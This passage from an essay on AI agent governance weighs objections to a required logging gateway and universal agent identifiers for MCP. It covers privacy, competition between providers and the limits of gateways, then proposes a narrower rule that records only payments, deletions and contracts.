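The privacy objection is that a single log could show where someone travels, which doctor they see and what they buy. If all services received the same permanent identifier, they could also combine their records, as advertisers do with device identifiers. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. The gateway would also attract spies and thieves, as the American telephone networks did. An agent could show each service a different code that only its gateway could link to the others, but this would not protect Ana from her employer, which runs the gateway.

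Competitors would worry about who ran a required gateway, because a model provider that operated one could see which rival models its customers used, favour its own tools and charge for access. Certification would cost a small developer proportionately more than a large cloud company. Open-source gateway software already exists and would lower the cost, but someone would still have to operate it, secure it and store the records. If each company could run its own gateway, no single operator would become a gatekeeper, but each company would control the evidence about its own agents.

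A gateway may also do less than people expect. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that companies need checks at other points too, including where tools run and where data leaves the system. In Ana's case, the gateway could confirm that the agent asked for a Tuesday flight, but not that the travel company booked one.

A narrower rule would meet some of these objections. It could apply only to actions such as payments, deletions and contracts, and let each company choose its own gateway. Snap already makes a similar distinction. Its agents start with read-only permissions and need approval from both their own team and the tool's owner to use a destructive tool. The engineering firm would have to record who asked for Ana's flight, which agent booked it and who approved the price, but could discard her searches. The travel company would have to keep its booking reference. Neither duty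 requires a new version of MCP or a universal agent identifier.
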